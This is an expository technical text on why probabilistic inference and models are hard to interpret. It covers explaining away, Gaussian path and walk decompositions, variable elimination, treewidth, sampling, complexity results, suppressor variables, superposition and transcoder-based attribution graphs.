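The set of variables that affect a conclusion changes as observations come in, even when the graph and tables are fixed. Suppose a machine stops if and only if its pump fails or its fuse blows. The two faults are independent, and each has a probability of 0.1. Before anyone checks whether the machine has stopped, learning the state of the fuse doesn't change the probability that the pump has failed.

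The machine stops with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If we see that it has stopped, the probability of a pump failure rises to 0.1 / 0.19, or 0.53. If we then find a blown fuse, the probability of a pump failure returns to 0.1, an extreme case of explaining away. If the fuse is intact, the pump must have failed. Observing the stop changes the correlation between the two faults from zero to −0.9.

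Likewise, when an effect has ten possible causes, observing the effect makes all 45 pairs of causes dependent. Anything relevant to one cause, such as the age of the fuse or the quality of the power supply, is then also relevant to the other nine. Observations can also close routes, as knowing about the tumour closed the route between the scan and cancer. A list of the variables that matter to the pump is therefore valid only for a particular set of observations, and any method that describes the routes in words has to recheck which are open when the observations change.

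### Exact sums over routes

In a Gaussian graphical model, we can divide the influence between distant variables exactly among the routes that connect them. The variables jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution, and the graph comes from the concentration matrix K, the inverse of the covariance matrix. Two variables have an edge between them if their entry in K is not zero. After rescaling, this entry gives their partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains when all other variables stay fixed.

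Jones and West (2005), in *Covariance decomposition in undirected Gaussian graphical models*, showed that the covariance between any two variables is a sum over the paths joining them. A path here visits no variable twice. The contribution of a path π through m variables, including its two ends, is

w(π) = (−1)^(m+1) × (|K_rest| / |K|) × ∏ κᵤᵥ

The product runs over the edges of the path, κᵤᵥ is the entry in K for an edge, the vertical bars stand for determinants, and K_rest is the part of K for variables not on the path. (If the path includes every variable, |K_rest| is 1.)

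If every partial correlation in a triangle of variables X, Y and Z is 0.25, and units are chosen so that the diagonal of the precision matrix K is 1, then the determinant of K is 0.78125. The direct edge from X to Y contributes 0.25 / 0.78125 = 0.32 to their covariance, and the path through Z contributes 0.25² / 0.78125 = 0.08. The total is 0.40, so 80% of the covariance comes through the direct edge. Each variable has a variance of 1.2, so the correlation between X and Y is 0.40 / 1.2 = 0.33.

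Contributions from different paths can also cancel. If the partial correlation is 0.25 between X and Y, 0.5 between X and Z, and −0.5 between Z and Y, the direct edge contributes 0.44 and the path through Z contributes −0.44. X and Y are then uncorrelated overall, despite the edge between them.

Jones and West's formula gives each path a number, but its determinants make the number hard to interpret. Roverato and Castelo (2019), in *Path Weights in Concentration Graphs*, split this number into a contribution computed with all variables off the path held fixed, and an inflation factor, which measures how strongly the variables on the path are tied to the rest of the graph. In the first triangle, the direct edge's 0.32 is a partial covariance of 0.267 times an inflation factor of 1.2. They give this simple interpretation for any path without a shortcut, which is an edge between two variables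 that are not consecutive on the path. The direct edge is a shortcut for the path from X through Z to Y, so that path's 0.08 is harder to interpret. On a tree, only one path connects any two variables, and their correlation is the product of the correlations along its edges.

For directed graphs, the older counterpart of Jones and West's decomposition is path analysis, which Sewall Wright introduced in 1921. The coefficients on its arrows carry causal information, as *Unifying Gaussian LWF and AMP Chain Graphs to Model Interference* (2018) points out. Jones and West's decomposition needs no causal assumptions, so it can't establish that changing X would change Y.

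*Walk-Sums and Belief Propagation in Gaussian Graphical Models* (Malioutov, Johnson and Willsky, 2006) replaced paths with walks, which may visit a variable or cross an edge any number of times. The weight of a walk is the product of the partial correlations along it, with no determinants. In the same units as above, the covariance is the sum of the weights of all walks between the two variables. In the first triangle, the walk straight from X to Y contributes 0.25, the walk through Z contributes 0.0625, and the three walks of three edges together contribute 0.047. The total approaches 0.40 as longer walks are added.

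A variable's mean can be traced exactly to the evidence behind it. The mean is the sum, over all walks that end at the variable, of each walk's weight times the evidence at the variable where it starts. One unit of evidence at X moves the mean of Y by 0.40, of which 0.25 comes directly, 0.0625 through Z, and the rest by longer walks.

Unlike the path sum, the walk sum has infinitely many terms and does not always converge. Malioutov and colleagues require the sum to be the same whatever order the walks are added in. They proved that this happens exactly when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of absolute partial correlations is below 1. Equivalently, the model must remain a valid distribution after replacing every negative partial correlation with its absolute value. All valid models on trees satisfy this condition, as do all valid models without negative partial correlations.

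A triangle in which every partial correlation is −0.6 fails the test, because the spectral radius is 1.2. The distribution is still valid, and the correlation between X and Y is −0.375. But the walks of one, two, three, four and five edges contribute −0.6, 0.36, −0.65, 0.65 and −0.86 to the covariance, and the contributions keep growing. The path sum still gives the exact covariance, −1.70 + 1.02 = −0.68, but it may not be illuminating, because the direct edge now contributes two and a half times the total.

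Walks also explain why belief propagation gets variances wrong in Gaussian models with cycles. When the condition holds, the algorithm includes every walk needed for the means, so the means are exact, but it includes only some of the walks needed for the variances. In the triangle with partial correlations of 0.25, it omits the walks that start at a variable and go round the cycle back to it, so it computes a variance of 1.155 instead of 1.2.

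The weights are less simple for two-valued variables such as the accounts. Malioutov and colleagues mention a related decomposition from statistical physics in which each walk's weight also includes a complicated multi-dimensional integral.

### Uncertainty about the edges

All of this assumes that we know the graph. Researchers often learn the graph from data, and an explanation that traces routes through it is only as reliable as the edges on those routes.

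Some uncertainty about a Bayesian network remains however much observational data researchers collect, because different networks can fit any data equally well. This is true of networks that are Markov equivalent, meaning that their graphs imply the same independences, such as the scan network and its reversed version. For a chain of eleven variables, choosing any variable as the starting point and directing all the arrows away from it gives eleven equivalent networks. Only one of them matches an explanation in which each variable acts on the next, from the first to the last. Experiments or outside knowledge can distinguish between these networks.

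The edges in a Markov random field have no direction, but the data may not be enough to settle which edges exist. Psychologists use these models to study, for example, how the symptoms of a disorder depend on one another. *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* (Huth et al., 2026) reanalysed 293 networks from 126 published papers. For each possible edge, it computed a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are with the edge and without it. The evidence for or against an edge was inconclusive in a third of cases (a factor between 1/3 and 3), weak in about half, and strong in fewer than 20% (a factor above 10 or below 1/10). Networks from larger samples gave more robust results. The paper does not conclude that the published findings are wrong, but it advises caution about individual edges.

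A network of ten variables has 45 possible edges and therefore about 35 trillion possible graphs, so researchers can rarely be confident that they have found the right one. *Bayesian Analysis of the Ordinal Markov Random Field* points out that they can still be confident about an edge that appears in almost all of the plausible graphs.

A long path exists only if every edge in it exists. Suppose an edge has a 50% probability before we see the data, and the data then favour it by a factor of 10. Its probability rises to 91%. If ten such edges form a path and we treat them as independent, the probability that all ten exist is only 39%. With a factor of 3 for each edge, it is 6%. Researchers can measure the correlation between the two ends without knowing the graph, so it may be well established even though the route by which one variable is supposed to influence the other remains in doubt.

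## Why inference algorithms are hard to follow

Even if we know the graph exactly, we can follow an inference procedure only if we know what its intermediate numbers mean and there are few enough to read.

### Variable elimination

Variable elimination removes variables one at a time until only the target is left. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2004) describes the steps. To remove a variable, the algorithm collects every table that includes it, multiplies them into one larger table and adds up the entries that differ only in that variable's value. The resulting table replaces the original ones.

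In the CT scan network, M → B → T, suppose the scan is positive and we want the probability of cancer. A positive scan has probability 0.95 with a tumour and 0.10 without one. Eliminating the tumour variable gives 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.27 with cancer and 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.1425 without it. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80 gives 0.054 and 0.114, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the 32% probability of cancer we found earlier. A doctor could check every step, since 0.27 is the probability of a positive scan for a patient with cancer.

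Other intermediate tables are easy to misread. Suppose age affects blood pressure, blood pressure affects whether a patient takes a certain drug, and age and the drug both affect dizziness. 30% of patients have high blood pressure, and 80% of them take the drug, compared with 2% of the others. Eliminating age produces a table of blood pressure and dizziness for each value of the drug variable. The entries for patients on the drug add up to 1, so they look like conditional probabilities. Read that way, they would give these patients a 30% probability of high blood pressure, but the probability in the model is 94%. The algorithm corrects the figure only later, when it multiplies by the table for the drug given blood pressure.

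*Identifying Structure and Semantics in Bayesian Network Inference* (Yan) shows that without evidence, every multiplication and addition yields a table of conditional probabilities, and gives ways to test whether a table matches the model's own distribution. With evidence, the entries often no longer add up to 1. *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (Jacobs, Széles and Stein, 2025) describes the need to rescale them as the main challenge for inference that works through a network piece by piece. According to *Visualizing the Elimination of Arbitrary Variables in Bayesian Networks* (Butz and Sasyniuk, 2026), the meaning of the intermediate steps is still one of the two main research areas in Bayesian network inference. The paper introduces a way to draw each step as a graph.

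### The size of the tables

Suppose one account has edges to 20 others, which have no edges among themselves. If the algorithm eliminates the central account first, the new table needs an entry for every combination of values of its 20 neighbours, or 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. If it eliminates the neighbours first, it gets the same final answer, but eliminating each one produces a table with only two entries.

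The width of an elimination order is the number of variables in the largest table the algorithm builds by multiplication, minus one. It is 20 for the bad order above and 1 for the good one. The treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any elimination order. It is 1 for a chain of a thousand accounts, 9 for ten accounts with an edge between every pair, and 20 for a square grid of 400 accounts. For a square grid of 10,000 accounts it is 100, so with two-valued variables every order produces a table with more than 10³⁰ entries.

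For a Bayesian network, we first have to connect all the parents of each variable to one another and drop the arrowheads. A symptom with 20 possible causes then ends up in a group of 21 mutually connected variables. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag explain in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010) that this is why engineers try to limit the number of parents. They also prove that no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth in polynomial time, unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the difficulty of logical puzzles, is false. Their proof doesn't rule out faster algorithms for particular kinds of network that have other useful features.

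### Junction trees and belief propagation

A junction tree organises the eliminations so that one run gives the exact posterior of every variable. The method adds edges until every cycle of more than three variables has an edge joining two variables that aren't adjacent in the cycle. It then groups mutually connected variables into clusters and joins the clusters in a tree. Neighbouring clusters exchange messages, each a table over the variables the two clusters share.

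For the ring A–B–C–D with tables of 0.75 and 0.25, we can add an edge between A and C, which gives the clusters {A, B, C} and {A, C, D}. The message from {A, C, D} to {A, B, C} holds 0.625 for A and C alike and 0.375 for A and C different. It acts as a compatibility table between two accounts that have no edge in the model. Reversing the table between C and D swaps the two numbers in the message, which is why A and B agreed less often after the reversal. We could equally have added an edge between B and D instead, and then this table would never have appeared.

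A full trace has only two messages for each pair of neighbouring clusters. But Ravanbakhsh notes that the method is equivalent to variable elimination, and its tables can be just as large. On the grid of 400 accounts, some cluster must contain at least 21 accounts.

Belief propagation keeps its messages small by sending information about one variable at a time. On the grid of 10,000 accounts, each round has 39,600 messages of two numbers each, so a full trace of 50 rounds has nearly two million messages. Each message summarises the evidence on one side of an edge, but may include some of it more than once if the graph has cycles, as in the triangle.

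The messages still have an exact mathematical meaning at a fixed point. According to Ravanbakhsh, they are exponentials of Lagrange multipliers in the Bethe free energy problem. A Lagrange multiplier measures how much the objective would change if we slightly relaxed a constraint. Here, the constraint is that the beliefs about a pair must agree with the beliefs about its members. An engineer might find this useful, but an investigator can't learn anything about the accounts from it.

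### Sampling

Gibbs sampling avoids large tables. It starts with an arbitrary value for every unobserved variable, then repeatedly picks one variable and redraws its value at random, with probabilities that depend on the current values of its neighbours. Under mild conditions, the share of redraws after which an account is marked as fraudulent approaches the exact posterior probability that it is fraudulent. Other Markov chain methods also change the values at random, but use different rules.

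Each step is easy to understand. In the current state, X and Y might be fraudulent and Z honest. With tables of 0.9 and 0.1, an account with no leaning and two fraudulent neighbours is set to fraudulent with probability 81/82. But the trace is a long list of random states, and the answer is a count over the whole list. A second run would produce a different list but, if both runs are long enough, almost the same answer.

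The count is unreliable until the sampler has visited the probable states in roughly the right proportions. A sampler that takes a long time to do this mixes poorly. For example, with four accounts, an edge between every pair, the same tables and no evidence, each account's exact posterior probability of fraud is 50%, but more than 99% of the probability belongs to just two states, all honest and all fraudulent. If all four are honest, a redraw makes an account fraudulent with a probability of only 1 in 730, and that account usually becomes honest again soon. The sampler needs about 6,400 redraws on average to get from one state to the other. A run of 1,000 redraws that starts with four honest accounts will therefore usually give a probability of fraud near zero, and an explanation based on that run would give reasons for a wrong answer. With ten honest accounts, the probability that a redraw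 makes an account fraudulent is about 1 in 387 million.

In *Interpretable Explanations for Probabilistic Inference in Markov Logic*, Al Farabi, Sarkhel and colleagues (2021) tried to explain answers in models where they expected poor mixing. A Markov logic network is a set of weighted logical formulas, such as "if a person's friend smokes, that person has asthma". Applying each formula to every combination of objects produces a Markov random field, so with a thousand people, this formula alone has a million copies.

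The weights themselves don't explain an answer. A formula linking fever to flu may have a larger weight than one linking cough to flu, but the cough formula matters more for a patient who has a cough and no fever. Al Farabi and colleagues therefore define the importance of a copy f for a query Q as

I(f, Q) = E[f | Q is true] − E[f]

where E is the expected truth value of f given the evidence. The importance is high if f holds more often in the possible states where Q is true than in all possible states. They show that it equals the rate at which the logarithm of Q's probability changes with the weight of f.

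Computing this exactly is as hard as inference, so they estimate it by Gibbs sampling. They argue that the estimates become unreliable as the number of objects grows, because each variable then appears in more copies of the formulas and has more influence on the others, which can slow mixing. They do not measure mixing. To address the problem, they group similar objects, build several small networks from samples of each group, run the sampler on each network and merge the resulting rankings.

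They tested the method on 1,544 Yelp reviews, 650 tweets about COVID-19 and 1,000 newsgroup articles. They measured how informative an explanation was by using only its formulas to predict the class of a text. The table shows the F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

| Source of the explanation | Reviews | Tweets | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks built from similar objects | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
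| Full network | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Small networks built at random | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The random networks had the same number of formulas as the others but did no better than the full network overall. The choice of formulas therefore matters, and faster mixing can't fully explain the improvement. Al Farabi and colleagues weighted the small networks using an indirect measure based on the importance scores, because measuring how closely each one matched the full network would have required reliable inference in the full network.

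### Variational approximation

Variational methods replace the posterior with the closest distribution from a family that is easier to handle, as Poole and Mackworth (2020) explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 9.4*. The simplest version, called mean field, treats all the variables as independent. It gives each variable a distribution qᵢ and updates these in turn until they settle:

qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ φᵢ(xᵢ) exp(Σⱼ Σ qⱼ(xⱼ) ln ψᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ))

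The outer sum runs over the neighbours j of i, and the inner sum over the values of xⱼ.

Suppose there are only two accounts, X and Y, joined by one edge whose table gives 0.9 when their labels match and 0.1 when they differ. Before the edge is considered, X has a 70% probability of being fraudulent and Y has 50%. The exact posteriors are 70% for X and 66% for Y, and belief propagation finds both. Mean field converges to 92% and 86% because X raises the probability for Y, which then raises the probability for X, even though the graph has no cycle.

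This trace is short, and every number in it is a probability that an account is fraudulent. But these probabilities come from a substitute model that treats the two accounts as independent, so a user could follow the entire computation and still be misled about X.

### How hard inference can be

Better algorithms cannot remove these difficulties in general. *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (Cooper, 1990) proved that exact inference in arbitrary Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for all networks would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, a large class that includes many problems for which nobody has found one. The result holds because Bayesian networks can encode logical puzzles, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*.

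In Park and Darwiche's version of the encoding, each unknown in a logical formula becomes a fair coin flip, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a variable whose probability table reproduces the operator's truth table. The probability that the variable for the whole formula is true is then the share of all assignments that satisfy the formula. For "neither x₁ nor x₂, and not x₃", it is 1/8. Deciding whether this probability is above zero is the same as deciding whether the formula can be true.

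This limits explanation as well as speed. If the probability is above zero, a single satisfying assignment shows why in a way anyone can check, but if it is zero, there may be no short explanation. If a short explanation that we could check quickly always existed, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most specialists doubt.

Approximation is no easier in the worst case. Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*, considered answers within a fixed distance ε of the true probability p, and answers between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). Finding either kind with a deterministic algorithm is NP-hard. A fast randomised algorithm that succeeded with high probability would mean that such algorithms could solve every problem in NP. (The fixed distance has to be less than 1/2, because an answer of 50% is never further off than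 that.)

These proofs rely on conditional probabilities very close to 0. For networks without such probabilities, *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) gives a fast randomised algorithm that applies when the number of observed variables is fixed. Huggins states the condition on the probabilities using the ratio of the largest to the smallest conditional probability of each value of a variable. The largest such ratio in the network must not grow faster than a polynomial in the network's size. In the scan network, the largest ratio is 18, because a negative scan has a probability of 0.90 without a tumour and 0.05 with one. For the machine that stops if and only if its pump fails or its fuse blows, the ratio is infinite.

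Finding the most probable values of a chosen set of variables, the MAP problem, is harder still. Engineers face it when they want the most probable combination of faults in a machine and don't care about the other variables. Park and Darwiche show that its yes-or-no version is complete for the class NP^PP. Informally, this means searching through exponentially many combinations, where checking even one requires a full probability calculation. MAP remains NP-complete on networks that are trees when we ignore the arrowheads, and even rough approximation is NP-hard there. An explanation of the evidence can therefore be hard to find even in a network where each individual probability is easy to compute.

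To find the most probable values of a chosen set of variables, variable elimination has to sum out all the other variables before it maximises over the chosen ones, which rules out many good elimination orders. In 100 random networks of 100 variables, Park and Darwiche found widths of 11 to 18 for ordinary probabilities. With 25 chosen variables, the widths rose to between 22 and 34.

A common shortcut is to find the most probable state of the whole network and read off the chosen variables, but this can give the wrong answer. Suppose a pump has failed with probability 0.6, and an irrelevant switch is equally likely to be in either of two positions if the pump has failed but is always in the same position if the pump works. The two states with a failed pump each have probability 0.3, so the most probable complete state is the one with a working pump, which has probability 0.4.

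### Are the transparent procedures slow?

An inference algorithm can be both fast and easy to follow. Meilă and de Marcken (2007), in *Variable Elimination*, describe variable elimination as easy to understand and, with the right order, as efficient as any other method that works for arbitrary tables. We can follow it by hand on a small network, and on a tree both it and belief propagation are fast and readable. On the grid of 400 accounts, variable elimination produces tables with a million entries, and their size makes them both slow to compute and impossible to read. We can't run it on a grid of 10,000 accounts, where belief propagation takes little compute.

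For exact methods, speed and readability both depend mainly on treewidth. Sampling does not fit the supposed trade-off between them either. Its individual steps are easy to read, but the four accounts above have only 16 possible states, and we could sum over all of them exactly in far less time than the sampler needs to move between the two probable ones.

### Compiling a network into a circuit

If users will query the same network many times, a program can do most of the computation in advance by compiling the network into an arithmetic circuit, a diagram of additions and multiplications. The circuit's inputs are the entries in the network's probability tables and a switch for each value of each variable, set to 1 if the value is compatible with the evidence and 0 otherwise.

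For a positive scan, we set the switch for a negative scan to 0 and leave the others at 1. The circuit then outputs the probability of the evidence, 0.168. The derivative of the output with respect to the tumour switch is 0.076, and dividing it by 0.168 gives the 45% found earlier. The derivative for the cancer switch gives the 32% in the same way. One forward pass and one backward pass through the circuit compute all the derivatives, much as training algorithms compute gradients in a neural network.

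The same circuit gives exact answers for every set of observations, but its size can grow exponentially with treewidth. Dal, Laarman and colleagues (2021) describe two patterns in the tables that can make it smaller: some combinations of the parents' values may give the same probabilities, and some outcomes may be certain. When an outcome is certain, the alternatives have probability zero, and each zero removes every product that contains it. Certainties can therefore make an exact circuit smaller, although they are what makes approximation hard in the worst case.

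Compiling a graphical model into a circuit helps less with readability than with speed. *Sum-Product Network Decompilation* (Butz, Oliveira and Peharz, 2019) contrasts Bayesian networks, which are easy to interpret but generally intractable, with sum-product networks, a type of circuit that supports many fast calculations but is typically harder to interpret. A large circuit has many intermediate sums and products that do not correspond to any named variable, so it shares some drawbacks with a neural network.

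Computing a neural network's output takes little arithmetic. The example with 110,301 parameters needs about 110,000 multiplications for any input, but its 200 hidden units have no names. In the grid of 400 accounts, every variable has a name and anyone can read the 760 compatibility tables, but computing one exact posterior by variable elimination takes hundreds of millions of multiplications.

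## Why linear models with many variables and deep networks are hard to read

The inputs of a linear model have names, and computing its output takes one multiplication per input, but its coefficients are hard to interpret. Each coefficient depends on which other inputs are in the model and how the inputs vary together, so an input can have a large coefficient and still be unrelated to the quantity the model predicts.

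### Coefficients that cancel noise

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors that record brain activity. The first picks up a signal of interest s and a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. The second picks up only the disturbance, so x₂ = d. The best linear model recovers the signal exactly as x₁ − x₂, with weights of 1 and −1. The weights are equal in size, although x₂ alone carries no information about the signal.

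In their second example, two classes of brain activity differ only in the first channel, but the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The second channel helps to remove noise from the first, which raises the correlation between the output and the true class from 0.83 to 0.92. But a surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

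Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable. Its weight can be arbitrarily large. A second sensor that recorded the disturbance at a tenth of its strength would need a weight of −10, according to the general formula in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). The paper concludes that such examples refute the widely accepted view that linear models are easy to interpret. The weight shrinks if the second sensor adds noise of its own. If that noise has the same variance as the signal and the disturbance, the best weights are 0.67 and −0.33.

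The example is a case of explaining away. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the signal and the disturbance are independent causes of x₁, so their arrows meet head to head at x₁ in the graph. On its own, x₂ gives no information about the signal. But if x₁ is 5, learning that x₂ is 4 shows that the signal is 1. The weight of −1 correctly describes what x₂ adds once we know x₁, and it misleads only readers who think it describes x₂ alone.

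The same weights can also arise from different data. If x₁ is a person's income and x₂ is their spending, the best model of their saving is again x₁ − x₂. Both inputs are informative about saving, even if they are independent of each other. We can't distinguish this model from the one with the sensors by its coefficients. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues describe how this matters in practice for a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using the attribute to predict performance at work, or it may be removing the attribute's irrelevant effect on another input.

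Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues offer a fix for linear models. They distinguish backward models, which compute the signal from the data, from forward models, which describe how the data arise from the signal. They convert a backward model into a forward one by replacing each weight with the rescaled covariance between that input and the model's output. For the two sensors this gives 1 and 0, which correctly locates the signal in the first. A Bayesian network whose arrows run from causes to effects is already a forward model. Its table for the CT scan gives the probability of a positive scan when the patient has a tumour, and a doctor can check that number without knowing which other tests the patient has had.

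### Correlated inputs and unstable selection

Coefficients are also unreliable when inputs nearly duplicate one another, a problem called collinearity. Suppose two inputs have the same variance and a correlation of 0.99, and the target equals the first plus some noise. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the first input and a model that puts it on the second make predictions that typically differ by only about 14% of an input's standard deviation. The standard error of each coefficient is about seven times as large as it would be with uncorrelated inputs. The data determine the sum of the two coefficients well but provide little information about how to divide it between them.

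When a linear model has more inputs than there are observations, the data can't determine the coefficients uniquely. If a model has 1,000 inputs and we have data on 100 patients, we can change the coefficients in at least 900 independent directions without changing the fitted value for any patient.

The lasso, a standard way to choose among so many solutions, minimises

Σₙ (yₙ − Σⱼ βⱼxₙⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

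where n runs over the observations and j over the inputs. The second term penalises the total size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. But for two identical inputs the penalty is the same whether the first gets all the weight, the second gets it all, or they share it. If the inputs are almost identical, small accidents of the sample decide which one survives. With ten such pairs, there are 1,024 ways to keep one input from each pair, and all of them may predict about equally well.

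*Sparse network-based models for patient classification using fMRI* describes this kind of instability in a classifier whose inputs are measures of connectivity between pairs of brain regions. The researchers cross-validated the model by repeatedly fitting it to part of the data and testing it on the rest, and each fit set different connections to zero. To get a single list of connections, they refitted the model to all the data. They then repeated the analysis with shuffled diagnoses to find which connections probably contributed to the predictions.

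A sparse model has fewer inputs to investigate, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues acknowledge, but it can still include suppressors. If the signal and the disturbance have the same variance, the first sensor alone accounts for half of the variance in the signal, and the two sensors together account for all of it. A method that can keep only two inputs out of a thousand may therefore fit best by keeping the suppressor and discarding inputs that are related to the target.

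Generalised additive models replace each coefficient with a curve:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

A doctor can see from the blood pressure curve where risk starts to rise, which a single coefficient can't show. But a linear model is an additive model whose curves are all straight lines, so the example of the two sensors also applies to additive models. The curve for x₂ would slope steadily downwards, even though x₂ is unrelated to the target.

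Like a compatibility table, a coefficient describes what happens when one variable changes and all the others stay fixed, not the overall association between two variables. A Markov random field contains the information needed to work out that association, but the coefficients of a regression are not enough because they leave out the distribution of the inputs. Deep networks also leave out this distribution, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the analysis of suppressors to non-linear models. Still, every coefficient in a linear model belongs to a named input, while most of the numbers in a deep network do not.

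### Units without names

Among deep networks, researchers now work hardest to interpret language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has two main parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running list of numbers at each position, called the residual stream.

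The network predicts each token in a single forward pass through its layers, and no layer sends anything back to an earlier one. A researcher with access to the network can record every intermediate value, change any of them and observe the effects. But the values are unlabeled, so the researcher still has to find out what each one represents.

A single unit in a deep network often doesn't represent any one thing. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022) used small networks to show that a network can represent more features than it has units, which they call superposition. The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, and two units. Each feature has a direction in the plane, at 120 degrees to the other two: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. To read off a feature, the network multiplies each unit's activity by the corresponding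 number in that feature's direction and adds the products.

| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A is active, the readings for B and C are −0.5 instead of 0. This interference is harmless if the next step sets negative values to zero, as it does in many networks. But when A and B are active together, their readings are only half their true values, and when all three are active, every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. If each of the three features is independently active in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one.

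The first unit responds to all three features and the second responds to two, so a researcher who studied the units one at a time would find no clear meaning in either. In larger networks, some features have no direction. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained toy models on data with 1,000 features and found that the models tended to represent the more frequent ones better. Most features were represented either at nearly full strength or hardly at all.

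### Activation patching

Activation patching is one way to find out what an internal value does. A researcher runs a network on two inputs, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and records the internal values. They run the second input again, but replace one value with the corresponding value from the first run. If the network now predicts "Paris" instead of "Rome", the replaced value carries information about the city. The method tests whether the value affects the prediction, not just whether the two are correlated, and it requires no assumption about what the value means.

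But the researcher has to choose which values to replace, and testing them one at a time can miss the important ones. Suppose an output is on whenever at least one of two units is on. If both are on, switching off either one alone leaves the output on, so both appear irrelevant. Testing all pairs would reveal the effect, and 200 units have only 19,900 pairs. But a larger group of units may share a function, and 200 units have about 10⁶⁰ possible subsets, which is too many to test.

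Finding the smallest part of a network that is enough to produce an output, often called a circuit, is hard in general. Suppose every unit in a network's first layer is on. A second-layer unit is on if at least one of the first-layer units connected to it is on, and the output is on if the whole second layer is on. Finding the smallest set of first-layer units that keeps the output on then means finding the fewest units whose connections together reach the entire second layer. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. In practice, researchers use shortcuts that may not find the smallest circuit. Computing this network's output takes only one forward pass, and the hard problem is finding a minimal explanation of it, whereas in a graphical model computing the answer can itself be NP-hard.

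### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Sparse autoencoders try to undo superposition by describing a network's activity as a combination of a few learned features from a large dictionary. In the basic version, the autoencoder takes a list of activations x, computes feature activities f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and reconstructs the activations as x̂ = Df + c. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

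‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second applies the lasso's penalty to features instead of coefficients, so training pushes the autoencoder to leave most features at zero.

In the example with three features, the three directions add up to zero, so activities of 3, 2 and 2 for A, B and C produce exactly the same unit values as 1, 0 and 0. The penalty selects the second description, which is the true one. When A and B are both active, the penalty can also improve on the simple readings by giving each feature its full value of 1.

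But if the dictionary can include a fourth direction, opposite to C, it can describe "A and B" as a single feature with an activity of 1. This incurs half the penalty of using two separate features. The dictionary reconstructs the activity perfectly and each feature has a clear label, but it would not show that A and B had occurred separately.

A transcoder uses the same idea to imitate a computation. It receives the input to a feed-forward part of the network and tries to predict the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. They minimised

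Σ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σˡ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖Dᵢˡ‖ aᵢˡ)

where the first sum also runs over the layers l. Here yˡ is the true feed-forward output of layer l, ŷˡ is the transcoder's version, aᵢˡ is the activity of feature i, ‖Dᵢˡ‖ is the overall size of its output weights, and c and λ are constants that the researchers choose. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs hardly more than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of active features than the lasso's is.

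Their largest transcoder for an experimental 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, they used 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. When the transcoder replaced the feed-forward parts of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's in half of the test cases. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

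### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use the transcoder to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how learned features influenced one another and the output on a single input. They run the original model on that input and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between each pair of tokens. They then hold these patterns fixed, replace the feed-forward parts with transcoder features, and add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original. The resulting model reproduces the original's output exactly on that input.

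Freezing also makes the direct effects between features linear. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value a × w, where a is the activity of s and w is the total weight of the direct connections from s to t. Each feature's input is then the sum of its incoming edges, so the graph divides the feature's activity exactly among its sources.

To measure how strongly a node affects the output, they add up the influence along all paths between them:

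B = A + A² + A³ + …

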